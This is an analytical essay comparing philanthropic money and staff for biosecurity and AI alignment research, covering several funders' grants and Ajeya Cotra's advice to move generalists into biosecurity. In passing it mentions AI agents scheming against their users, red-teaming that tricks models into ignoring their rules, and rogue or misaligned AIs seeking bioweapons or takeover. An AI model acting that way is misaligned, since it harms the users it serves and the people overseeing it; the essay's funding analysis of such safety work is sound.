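- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and nobody has time to check every grantee every few months.
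- It may be waiting for a review that the staff can't do yet.

The last two are shortages of staff, but the second is a judgement about money. When Coefficient Giving turns down a useful project because the return is too low, it assumes that it can find a better use for the money, perhaps in a later year. Respirators have to meet the same standard, so money spent on them does have an opportunity cost. Berger's letter supports this, saying that funding "still falls well short of the opportunity set". Both accounts can be true if staff time limits what Coefficient Giving can spend this year and its wealth limits what it can spend over 20 years.

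The first reason makes the objection stronger against small donors than against Coefficient Giving. If alignment organisations want money that doesn't come from Coefficient Giving, they lose more when a small donor spends a dollar on respirators than when Coefficient Giving does.

### How little of the money pays for hardening

The objection is about hardening, but biosecurity grants also pay for prevention. In August 2025, Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that most of his budget went to prevention, but that this might change because parts of the four pillars could use much more money and attract other philanthropists. If hardening received less than half of the 2025 budget, it received less than $33 million, or about 9 per cent of what went to AI safety.

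Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a call for biosecurity projects that closed in May, gives a more detailed picture. The team expected to spend more than $100 million that year and named four kinds of work that it most wanted to fund:

1. Transmission suppression covers respirators, air filters and disinfectant vapours, and all of it is hardening.
2. Technical safeguards and governance covers DNA screening and controls on AI models, and it is prevention.
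3. Policy and advocacy is mixed. Of ten example projects, three promote hardening, through respirator stockpiles, detection and portable air cleaners. One combines hardening and prevention, and the rest concern prevention or general awareness.
4. Field-building recruits and trains people for both.

The team warned applicants that it was much less likely to fund detection, ultraviolet disinfection and medical countermeasures, which are outside these priorities. Two of Snyder-Beattie's four pillars are therefore outside the core of his team's call.

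The call doesn't assign amounts to the four kinds of work. If each received a quarter of the money, transmission suppression alone would make hardening 25 per cent of the total, and adding a third of the policy and field-building money would bring it to about 40 per cent. The number of people in the field suggests a smaller share. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, which announces a training programme, cites an estimate by Chris Bakerlee of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team that about 160 people work full time on existential biological risk. It adds that potentially fewer than 30 of them, less than a fifth, work on the four pillars.

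If hardening's share is between a fifth and two fifths, it received roughly $30 million to $60 million of the 2026 money up to early September, or 3 to 6 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in the whole year. A single large purchase would make this estimate wrong. Coefficient Giving already supports ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for critical infrastructure workers.

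The same shares allow a rough test of the narrower objection, which counts only takeover risk. In 2025, hardening would have received $13 million to $26 million, or 8 to 17 per cent of the $157 million for technical AI safety. By the earlier condition, hardening is the better use of money only if it would prevent a larger percentage of takeovers than this. In the two earlier illustrations, it would prevent 10 per cent, which falls inside the range, or 1 per cent, which would make alignment research clearly better. This test uses one funder's money and assumes that both kinds of work respond equally well to extra spending.

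Buying the respirators would be a much bigger commitment. In part I, Snyder-Beattie wrote that protecting tens of millions of people, including essential workers, might be feasible even with today's philanthropic budgets. His plan includes nearly $500 million for respirators, more than three times what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by early September. If Coefficient Giving bought them all in 2026, biosecurity would receive about 65 per cent as much as AI safety. None of the balanced ratios above is close to that.

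A purchase on that scale is also unusual because it can use hundreds of millions of dollars but little of a grantmaker's time. If the funder has more money than its staff have time to grant, a large, simple order is a sensible use of it, and $500 million is only about 2.4 per cent of the donors' roughly $21 billion. The purchase would do more harm to alignment research if the donors expected to spend their whole fortune before AI becomes dangerous, since every dollar would then have another use.

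### Grants that belong to both fields

Some of the biosecurity budget pays for AI safety work. In its 2026 call, the team's main interest where AI and biology meet was in tests that show what AI models can do and safeguards against people who misuse them. Its examples included:

- tests of whether a model can help experts create new and dangerous pathogens;
- an organisation that regularly tries to get past AI companies' safeguards, for instance by tricking a model into ignoring its rules or evading checks on who the user is;
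- better classifiers, which are programs that detect when someone is using a model to cause harm;
- studies of how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, are catching up on abilities relevant to biological weapons.

All of this is AI safety work, whichever budget pays for it. If a quarter of the 2025 biosecurity money went to work like this, counting it as AI spending would reduce biosecurity's share from 19 to 13 per cent. That would close about half of the gap to the 8 per cent that the midpoint risks imply.

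Most of these grants fund protection against people who misuse a model, though, which isn't alignment research. A safeguard that stops a terrorist from using a chatbot may do nothing about a system that tries to take over. But some prevention work could help against both misuse and takeover, so hardening isn't the only biosecurity work that could reduce takeover risk. The call's goal is to keep biological weapons away from "terrorists, states, or AI agents", and a company that checks its DNA orders might refuse one from a rogue AI as well as one from a human.

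These grants are also the ones most likely to take people from alignment research. Testing models and building classifiers requires machine learning researchers, whom alignment teams also want to hire, while stockpiling respirators mostly requires people who understand manufacturing and logistics. Founders are scarce too. Through its new programme, Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving is looking for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, and Oehlsen thinks many of them now work at frontier AI companies. An engineer who leaves one of those companies to test its biological safeguards can't start an alignment laboratory at the same time.

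## How other philanthropic funders divide their money

If Coefficient Giving turns down a respirator grant, its staff can later spend the money on alignment research, because the same donors pay for both. Some other funders have a single budget for which biosecurity and AI proposals compete directly. Others set a separate budget for each field before anyone applies, and specialist funders support only one field. How much alignment research loses to a biosecurity grant depends on which kind of funder made it.

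### A shared pot with published numbers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the grants from the 2025 round, in which twelve evaluators divided $34.33 million. Each evaluator drew curves estimating how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. Tallinn drew similar curves for how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software combined the two sets of curves into a list of grants, and he could then adjust the amounts. This process compares marginal returns as the earlier model does, but uses the evaluators' judgement in place of R, f and x.

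SFF doesn't label its grants by field, but for *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum user assigned each of the 89 recipients one or two causes based on its website. The low estimate for a field counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly in it, and the high estimate adds the full grant of every mixed organisation. The best guess, the average of the two, is $29.4 million for AI and $2.6 million for biosecurity, which is 9 per cent of the AI figure. That is very close to the 8 per cent that balances the two fields at the midpoint risks, though the fields can be balanced overall without each funder being balanced.

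The low estimate for biosecurity equals the sum of two grants: $1.5 million to SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, and $754,000 to SecureBio. SecureDNA's grant was the fourth-largest of the round and pays for prevention. Even if all the other money in the high estimate paid for hardening, hardening would have received about $1.4 million, or 5 per cent of what went to AI.

Suppose the evaluators had refused both grants:

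1. The software would have offered each freed dollar to whichever remaining applicant had the highest marginal return.
2. Most of those applicants work on AI. If the $2.6 million for biosecurity had followed the pattern of the other grants, about $2.4 million of it would have gone to AI organisations.
3. Most AI organisations on the list don't do alignment research. The two largest grants went to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI Policy Institute. A rough count of the groups that mainly do alignment research or train people for it, such as FAR AI and the Eisenstat Research Program, gives about $5 million, or 17 per cent of the AI money. Adding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now works mostly on policy and public communication, raises that to 23 per cent.
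4. Alignment research would have gained $400,000 to $550,000, or roughly a sixth to a fifth of the biosecurity money.

The estimate assumes that an additional dollar would be divided the same way as the average one, which may not be true. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists organisations that could use more money than Tallinn gave. So at least some applicants were short of money and could have used any that was freed up.

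Some of the money freed from biosecurity might also have attracted other donations. Nearly $10 million of the round was matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. FAR AI's $919,000 included $719,000 in matching pledges, while SecureDNA and SecureBio had none. A dollar moved from SecureDNA into a one-to-one pledge for an alignment group could bring alignment a second dollar, unless the second donor would have given it to another alignment group anyway.

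On the other hand, the total a funder gives may grow when applications are good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* compares each round's total with the estimate published beforehand. Every round from the second half of 2022 to 2025 exceeded the top of its estimate, which was $10 million to $20 million for the 2025 round. If Tallinn gives more when he sees more good proposals, part of SecureDNA's grant was extra money, and refusing it would have freed less than $1.5 million for anyone else. But the rounds may have exceeded their estimates simply because the estimates were cautious.

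The choice of evaluators matters a great deal. SFF divided them into a main panel of six and two panels of three, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness. The main panel recommended almost all of the money for SecureDNA and SecureBio, about 15 per cent of its total recommendations. The freedom panel had nearly as much influence over the round ($14.0 million against the main panel's $15.0 million) but recommended $77,000 for the two organisations. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI and are among the people most worried about AI takeover, sat on the main panel. The published totals combine the scores of all six members, so they don't show whether either man favoured biosecurity.

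### A shared pot with money left over

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, also runs a shared pot, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. It divides its work by method, under headings such as diplomacy and research, and not by field. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* lists ten grants worth $1.68 million. Sorted by subject, they come to about:

- $690,000 for nuclear risk;
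- $390,000 for AI;
- $600,000 for three projects that cover both AI and biology, among them a government placement for an expert and talks between American and Chinese specialists.

No grant was for biosecurity alone, and none was for alignment research.

The fund received $8.25 million that year, much of it late, and still had $7.46 million in early December. If its managers had refused the $150,000 for the government placement, the fund would have kept that money too. Alignment research would have gained nothing in 2025 and perhaps nothing later, because the managers want to fill gaps between narrower funds, in what they call an "all-hazards approach".

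Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) shows where some of the balance went next. Five grants worth about $1.16 million paid mainly for tests of AI models' ability to manipulate people, a common format for test results, and policy work. Two of the recipients, which received a total of $401,600, also work on biosecurity, but Founders Pledge counted both grants as AI because of what the money was for. Sammy Martin, the researcher who explained the funding choice, argued that regulators have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means, and that the EU would begin enforcing its rules in August. This argument supports funding AI evaluation now, but it doesn't show how much biosecurity should get or why evaluation should come before alignment research.

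### Separate pots

Longview Philanthropy advises large donors. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, its staff wrote that it had directed more than $50 million in 2025. People who give over $100,000 can choose between private funds for frontier AI, digital sentience (the possible consciousness of AI systems) and nuclear weapons. Longview sends reports on these funds only to donors, so that it can support confidential or riskier projects. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but does not give the amounts.

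Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* lists biosecurity as one of three grant areas, but Longview has no private fund for it. Its staff can still investigate a biosecurity project and recommend it to a donor. A donor who rejects the project keeps the money, and the Frontier AI Fund receives it only if the donor chooses to give it there. The donor could instead ask for another biosecurity project or spend the money on something else. Going into 2026, Longview had six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, so donors would probably hear about more AI projects than biosecurity ones.

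Money set aside for AI doesn't necessarily go to alignment. Under the same post, a commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but doubted that the Digital Sentience Fund would do much about AI takeover. The latter fund's manager replied that he gives some weight to averting takeover, but that it isn't the fund's main goal.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, combines the two arrangements. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reported in March that the foundation had promised to give away $1 billion within a year. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) divides this money among life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and programmes still to come. A vaccine grant from the life-sciences programme would therefore not compete with alignment research, unless the directors later changed the size of the programmes.

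Within the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program, however, biosecurity shares a budget with the safety of AI models and the protection of children. The biosecurity work covers both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the whole program, so if he turned down a proposal for air filters, he could give the money to model safety instead. The plans for model safety cover independent tests, industry standards and foundational research, but only the foundational research is likely to include much alignment research.

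The foundation hasn't announced how it will divide the resilience money, but the amounts could easily be larger than everything else described here. If 5 per cent of the $1 billion went to biosecurity, that would be $50 million, about one and a half times the whole SFF round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has added separate budgets for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. For 2026, it planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including $6 million to $12 million for these three themes. Each theme has its own evaluators. AI and biosecurity still compete with each other in the main round, but neither competes with the themes for money.

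### Specialists

*GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) describes Sentinel Bio as a non-profit fund that pays only for work on pandemic risk. If its staff reject a respirator project, they look for another pandemic project. Alignment research gains only if donors who care about AI become discouraged and move their money out of Sentinel Bio. Sentinel Bio also advises other donors. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* records that it recommended a $1.076 million grant from an outside donor to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That donor, too, would have kept the money if the advice had been different.

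The nearest counterpart in AI safety is the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The fund also pays for some biosecurity work. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users, and the California Institute of Technology to detect dangerous proteins that imitate natural ones. If the fund's managers had rejected the protein project, they could have paid for more work like Apollo's, unless they had reserved a fixed amount for each call.

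So biosecurity can compete with alignment research more directly inside a specialist AI fund than at a funder that pays for many causes. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a new fund for technical AI safety and governance that will, for now, support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. That would include a test of whether a chatbot helps people make pathogens, but presumably not an ordinary respirator stockpile, so physical protection of this kind can't take money from alignment research there.

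The Transformative AI Fund appeared as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was closing. The LTFF supported several causes, but one of its managers wrote in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything* that it paid for only a small amount of work outside AI and biosecurity. Longview is also closing its public fund for several causes, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022 for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Its managers explain in Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running such a fund takes sustained time and attention, and that Longview is better at advising major donors.

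Neither closure reflected a judgment about biosecurity, but small donors who used to leave the split to a fund manager must now more often pick a field themselves. For those who still want someone else to decide, Longview suggested the Risks and Resilience Fund at Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

### What donors meant their money for

A fund's rules matter less when its donors have already decided what to support. In December 2025, NextBillion's *Sentinel Awarded $100 Million to Prevent Pandemics* (2025) announced that the MacArthur Foundation was giving $100 million to an outbreak-surveillance project led from the Broad Institute and a Nigerian university. (The project is unrelated to Sentinel Bio.) That is more than Coefficient Giving spent on all biosecurity that year. MacArthur supports many causes and could in principle fund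 alignment research. But if it had rejected this project, the money would most likely have gone to another project in health or development, so it would be a mistake to count the $100 million as lost to alignment.

Promises to small donors can bind a fund too. In *Closing the LTFF*, the managers wrote that donors had trusted them to use the money for its stated purposes, so they thought it right to close the fund once they were leaving. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that its staff's favourable view of the LTFF doesn't carry over to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because that fund has a new team and an altered scope.

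Biosecurity spending takes a donor's money from alignment research only if the donor would have accepted alignment research as a substitute. An LTFF donor probably would have, since the fund supported both fields. Founders Pledge is a less clear case. In its *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, one donor, Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, says he gave because of advanced AI and rising geopolitical tension, and that he sees "global resilience" as a way to reduce the worst risks. He might want to fund respirators but not a study of language models. If the managers moved everything to alignment research, they might lose him as a donor, along with the money that had gone to biosecurity.

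### What adds up and what is missing

| Funder | Period | AI safety | Biosecurity | Mixed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 round | $29.4 million | $2.6 million | unlabelled; the outside count averages a low and a high estimate |
| Founders Pledge | 2025 | $0.4 million | none on its own | $0.6 million, filed by method |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | part of over $50 million | part of the same | split not public |
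| OpenAI Foundation | year from March 2026 | part of at least $1 billion | part of the same | both under AI resilience |

Only the top two rows can be added. They show about $30 million for AI, $2.6 million for biosecurity and $0.6 million for both. Adding them to Coefficient Giving's 2025 figures lowers biosecurity funding from 19 to 18 per cent of AI safety funding. If all of Longview's $50 million went to AI, the figure would be about 16 per cent. Coefficient Giving's choices therefore largely set the ratio for this group of funders in 2025.

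The OpenAI Foundation could change that. If it gave $100 million each to biosecurity and model safety, the biosecurity money would equal two thirds of what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by early September. The model safety money would add only about a tenth to Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety spending for the year.

Figures are also missing for the LTFF's last year, Sentinel Bio's annual total, and the SFF's 2026 grants, which it planned to announce between September and the end of November. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts all philanthropic funding for catastrophic biosecurity at "tens to low hundreds of millions annually", a range too wide to show whether the field gets more or less than its balanced share.

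New donors are the largest unknown. The managers of the Transformative AI Fund are betting that a lot of philanthropic money will arrive soon, and they want to make early grants to new projects so that the field can absorb it. If they are right, alignment research will soon lack organisations more than money, and cancelling a biosecurity grant will help alignment research less than it would today.

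## Ajeya Cotra's advice to leave AI safety for biosecurity

Biosecurity can compete with alignment research for people as well as money. On 2 October 2025, Ajeya Cotra advised some generalists to switch from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She posted the advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good.

Cotra still thought AI was the much larger problem, putting existential risk at about 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. But biology seemed far more neglected to her and had plenty of straightforward work that could "take a big bite out of the problem". She suggested applying to Snyder-Beattie's team, which was helping to start organisations for pathogen detection, equipment stockpiles and sterilisation. She wrote that such clear tasks were much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety. Alignment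 research is technical, so her complaint applies mostly to AI policy, strategy and communications.

Cotra used "generalists" to mean people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. She thought the move would especially suit those with a background in mechanical engineering, materials science or physics. She welcomed biologists too, but said a biology background matters less than people assume. Her advice was also for people who can't tell whether their AI work does any good, and people who prefer technical problems with quick feedback over communications and politics. She exempted anyone who is a good fit for machine-learning research, the skill alignment teams most want.

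Cotra admitted that biology was "definitely not my lane". Julian Hazell shared her post in *julianhazell's quick takes* and told generalists to at least strongly consider biosecurity, though he hadn't thought about it much either. In *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, Tyler John gave similar but more limited advice, that the next three to five entrepreneurial people who can't decide between the fields should choose biology. These endorsements are not fully independent, because Hazell was responding to Cotra, and Cotra took her biological estimate largely from Snyder-Beattie, who was hiring for the jobs in question.

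Snyder-Beattie had given 80,000 Hours similar reasons for his own choice of field, including that, by his count, fewer than 100 people were working full time on the worst cases. He had started out at an institute in Oxford where everyone was focused on AI. He also said he didn't think AI risk was more than ten times as important as biological risk. His own figures, 30 per cent for AI and 1 to 3 per cent for biology, make the AI risk 10 to 30 times larger. When Wiblin asked him about this, he said that tractability and neglectedness could still outweigh the difference.

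### The replies

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked whether the 1 to 3 per cent included biological catastrophes that AI helps to cause, and whether it allowed for superintelligence arriving soon. Cotra replied that Snyder-Beattie's timelines were about as short as hers and that his numbers took them into account. She also guessed that the figure left out misaligned AIs that use bioweapons.

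Lifland also doubted that existential risk was the right thing to compare, because AI will shape the future even if nobody goes extinct. He mentioned the value of making that future better, the risk of suffering on a vast scale, and coups carried out with AI. Cotra accepted that someone who cares about these things and is good at working on them has a much stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she said that most generalists in AI safety work on takeover and ordinary misuse, and that this work is easy to compare with biosecurity.

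Cotra's answer is good for those generalists, but weaker for anyone whose work has benefits besides preventing AI takeover, such as a policy analyst whose proposals would also prevent coups. Someone who thinks these other benefits matter as much as preventing takeover should double R, the size of the AI risk, when deciding whether to leave.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the case for biosecurity, writing that there wasn't much evidence for existential risk from biology. He said he'd had a very hard time getting anyone to tell him what they were worried about, and when they did, he didn't find it very plausible. Snyder-Beattie replied with one example, mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk if people were unprepared for it.

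This shows that at least one specific danger exists, but Snyder-Beattie's current estimate of the risk is well below 1 to 3 per cent. He said in his interview that he used to put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2 per cent, but lowered it to perhaps 0.25 per cent after nearly all the scientists involved agreed not to make them. He put the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10 per cent but not more than 80.

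The rest of the estimate is hard for an outsider to check. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part I*, Snyder-Beattie mentions numerous cases in which someone broke an assumption about how dangerous a pathogen could be, but he won't describe them publicly. Keeping quiet about weapons is sensible, but it leaves sceptics like Thorstad with little to examine. Snyder-Beattie also partly agrees with Thorstad, since he now thinks biological threats are unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

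### How many people work on each problem

The earlier formula also works for people if x is the number of full-time staff instead of the money already there. At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, 25 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for biosecurity, AI safety should have 12.5 times as many people as biosecurity if both fields are equally tractable. For the 100 people Snyder-Beattie mentioned, that means 1,250 in AI safety.

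The latest figure for biosecurity is somewhat higher, at about 160 people. This is Chris Bakerlee's estimate, which sharmaayushmaan repeated in July 2026 in *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*. Bakerlee counted everyone at organisations devoted to existential biological risk, but not people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job. Adding the rest of the biosecurity field would change what the number measures, since people there seldom work on catastrophic or engineered pandemics, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*.

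*Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, gives a figure of about 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy, all at organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. The page attributes a much higher figure, "several thousand", to 80,000 Hours, which includes researchers at universities and large AI companies in its count.

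The table below shows how much good the next person would do in AI safety for each unit of good they would do in biosecurity. AI safety is the better choice when the value is above 1. The last column credits biosecurity with a tenth of AI risk, or 2.5 points, as in the earlier illustration. The 3,000 stands in for "several thousand".

| AI safety staff | Biosecurity staff | AI 25%, biology 2% | AI 25%, biology 4.5% |
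|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,100 | 160 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3,000 | 160 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If AI safety has 1,100 people, biosecurity has 160, and biosecurity gets no credit for reducing the risk of AI takeover, then AI safety is the understaffed field. It would need 2,000 people to match its share of the risk. Cotra was right that far fewer people work on biosecurity, but by her own estimates the two fields differ even more in risk than in staff. Her advice therefore holds only if biosecurity is at least 1.8 times as tractable as AI safety. She may well believe it is, since half of her argument was that biosecurity has clear and useful tasks.

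The case for the advice is stronger if hardening also protects against misaligned AI, or if the higher count of AI safety staff is right. Some evidence suggests that 1,100 is too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reportedly counted about 373 people focused on making AI safe at four companies, including around 200 at OpenAI. The list behind the 1,100 has only about 25 people at OpenAI. But even if all 373 were missing from the list, the total would be under 1,500. To reach 2,000, one would also have to count many academics or assume that the field has grown quickly since 2025.

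Cotra's ranges are wide enough to change the answer by themselves. At 20 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for biosecurity, with 160 people in biosecurity, the next person would do equal good in either field if about 1,070 people worked in AI safety, which is almost exactly the lower count. At 30 and 1 per cent, that number rises to 4,800. Someone who agrees with Thorstad and counts only mirror bacteria, at 0.25 per cent, would conclude that the next person does about 14 times as much good in AI safety.

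Cotra's advice, where it is right, applies to a limited number of people. If AI safety has 1,100 people, biosecurity has 160, and biosecurity gets credit for a tenth of AI risk, about 30 people could move before the two fields were in balance. If AI safety has 3,000 people and biosecurity gets no such credit, the number is about 75. These estimates fit Cotra's wording, "a number of generalist EAs", and her post is not a case for moving a large part of the AI safety field.

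In the table, the two fields never differ by much more than a factor of three, and a person's own fit can matter far more than that. A good policy analyst who would be a mediocre manager of respirator factories should probably stay where she is, whichever count is right.

An older comparison led to the same advice. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reported that 18 per cent of engaged effective altruists worked on AI alignment and 4 per cent on biosecurity. Someone in biosecurity compared this with Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of extinction within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. AI had 4.5 times the people but only three times the risk, which suggested that more people should move to biosecurity. On the newer counts, AI safety has about seven times as many people as biosecurity. Ord's estimates would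 still favour biosecurity, by a wider margin than before, but Cotra's midpoints favour AI safety because they make its risk 12.5 times as large.

According to sharmaayushmaan, physical defences, detection and medicines could reduce almost 95 per cent of existential biological risk. That number looks like Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the share of risk that comes from attacks on human bodies, which the defences are meant to address. His team expects the defences to remove at least half of the risk.

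### Which jobs draw on the same people

Job adverts give some idea of who would leave alignment research for biosecurity. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*, a bulletin on global catastrophic biological risk, advertised about 15 kinds of post, not counting open calls. Only one, a research scientist for AI safety at the biology institute Biohub, clearly requires a machine-learning researcher. About five are operations or support jobs, including chief operating officer of Sentinel Bio.

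Cotra exempted machine-learning researchers from her advice, but biosecurity does hire some. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 and added expertise in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. The team tests whether AI models make people better at causing biological harm. MATS, a programme best known for training alignment researchers, also has a biosecurity fellowship. When a researcher leaves an alignment team for this work, alignment research loses them directly, but hardening isn't the cause, since the work would continue even if people stopped buying respirators.

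Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on respirators and clean air, was looking for respiratory protection officers and people to research buildings. Bakerlee would like someone to design a particle sensor that fits inside a respirator and costs less than $1 to stockpile. A mechanical engineer who takes one of these jobs almost certainly wasn't going to do alignment research, and neither was a virologist. But AI companies do compete for virologists who know about weapons. Google DeepMind, for example, was hiring someone to lead its analysis of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

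Among policy staff, biosecurity and AI overlap a great deal, and some people work in both. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government, was recruiting contractors across its biosecurity and AI work. Its director of biosecurity policy, Cassidy Nelson, has joined the European Commission's scientific panel under the EU AI Act. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance wanted a specialist in both AI and biosecurity. When someone who works in both fields moves to biosecurity full-time, AI policy loses part of their time, but alignment research is not directly affected.

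**Operations staff.** Cotra's advice conflicts most with what AI safety organisations have since said they need. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (Topaz et al., 2026) describes a critical shortage of programme managers, operators and leaders, and calls non-research staff a binding constraint. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports a scarcity of senior operators and people who know the field well. According to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, BlueDot Impact's announcement for a training event, adverts for research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other jobs often attract only a few.

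How much an organisation loses when somebody leaves depends on how many good applicants it has. If the head of operations at an alignment institute moves to a respirator non-profit and the best replacement is half as good, the institute loses half of what she contributed. If a junior researcher leaves instead and 30 qualified people apply, the replacement may be nearly as good, and the institute loses little. So the people Cotra exempted may often be easier to replace than those she invited to leave.

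This doesn't hold for the best researchers, since a qualified applicant isn't necessarily an excellent one. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what employers want, and the best candidate is often much better than the second best. Some of the evidence for a shortage of generalists also comes from organisations that train them. Still, biosecurity organisations report the same shortage, so either field would be worse off if an excellent operator left it for the other.

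Some people training as researchers would be better at running projects, and they might ease the shortage in both fields. Topaz and colleagues note that research programmes now train thousands of people a year, and that ambitious junior people choose them partly because generalist careers have no clear route in. If a trainee like this leaves an unsuitable research fellowship to run a respirator project, biosecurity may gain a good manager while alignment research loses a weak researcher.

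A founder of an alignment organisation has to recognise good alignment research, or hire someone who can. Snyder-Beattie needed someone senior to run a non-profit that would manufacture and distribute respirators. A person with a background in supply chains could do that and probably wouldn't start an alignment laboratory. People who could do both jobs are presumably rare, but nobody has measured how rare, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds no systematic data on a shortage of founders. The two fields compete more clearly for grantmakers, because only a few dozen people in the world make AI safety grants and a good grantmaker could work in either field.

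Alignment research loses most from a move to hardening when the person moving is an operator, founder or grantmaker who would otherwise have served alignment organisations. If that person would otherwise have worked on AI policy, the loss is to AI policy instead.

### Routes into biosecurity

Several programmes now help people make the move Cotra recommended, though most recruit from well beyond AI safety. In the post that repeats the figure of 160, sharmaayushmaan lists courses from BlueDot Impact and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, fellowships from Pivotal and others, and career-transition grants from Coefficient Giving. sharmaayushmaan asks for people with experience in government, national security, supply chains and logistics, few of whom would otherwise seek alignment jobs, but also welcomes people from the traditional AI safety crowd who want to work on problems where AI and biology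 meet. This second group may well have been doing alignment research.

Some organisations recruit for both AI safety and biosecurity. Kairos, which finds and trains people for AI safety, runs a residency for generalists and the research training programme SPAR. It has also taken over the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops for people who want careers in either field. A student who chooses biosecurity at one of these workshops isn't leaving an alignment team, but she might have joined one a few years later. Alignment does lose someone if she was a promising machine-learning student, but Cotra advised such students to stay in AI.

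The number of newcomers biosecurity can use depends on the people already working in it. sharmaayushmaan, who has helped launch and grow several mentored research programmes, sees the number of available mentors as the biggest constraint. Max Görlitz, who works on biosecurity policy, commented that most of his impact might come from helping other people do good work instead of doing his own. Comparing 160 with 2,000 assumes that the next recruit has something useful to do. If too few experienced people can guide newcomers, biosecurity will get less out of each additional generalist until some of the earlier ones can mentor.

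Moves into biosecurity can also be temporary. Another commenter on the post had no plans to work in biosecurity, but answered a forum post with a very basic product demonstration and then spent a year working on how to screen customers who order DNA. At most a handful of people had made that problem their priority. The commenter may now leave biosecurity to help non-technical effective altruist organisations use AI, which seems even more neglected at the moment. A year-long move takes much less from alignment research than a permanent one, even when the person came from an alignment team.

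## Estimates of cost per life and per unit of risk

The comparisons of budgets and staff assume that the same proportional increase in effort removes the same share of the risk in either field. A few people have instead tried to estimate the cost of saving a life or reducing risk by a given amount. Their estimates differ by factors of thousands, mostly because of a few guessed inputs.

### A $250 billion health programme

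Eight years before *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie worked with Piers Millett, another biosecurity researcher, on the cost of reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated that risk in three ways:

- They took the results of an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05 per cent for a natural one.
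- They started from a risk assessment of American research on potential pandemic pathogens, which put the yearly chance of an accident causing a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. Then they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would become an existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary".
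- They extrapolated from past terrorism, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer. If that pattern holds for attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, and a tenth of those lead to extinction, the yearly risk is about 1.4 in a million. Similar reasoning about wars gives 0.5 in a million.

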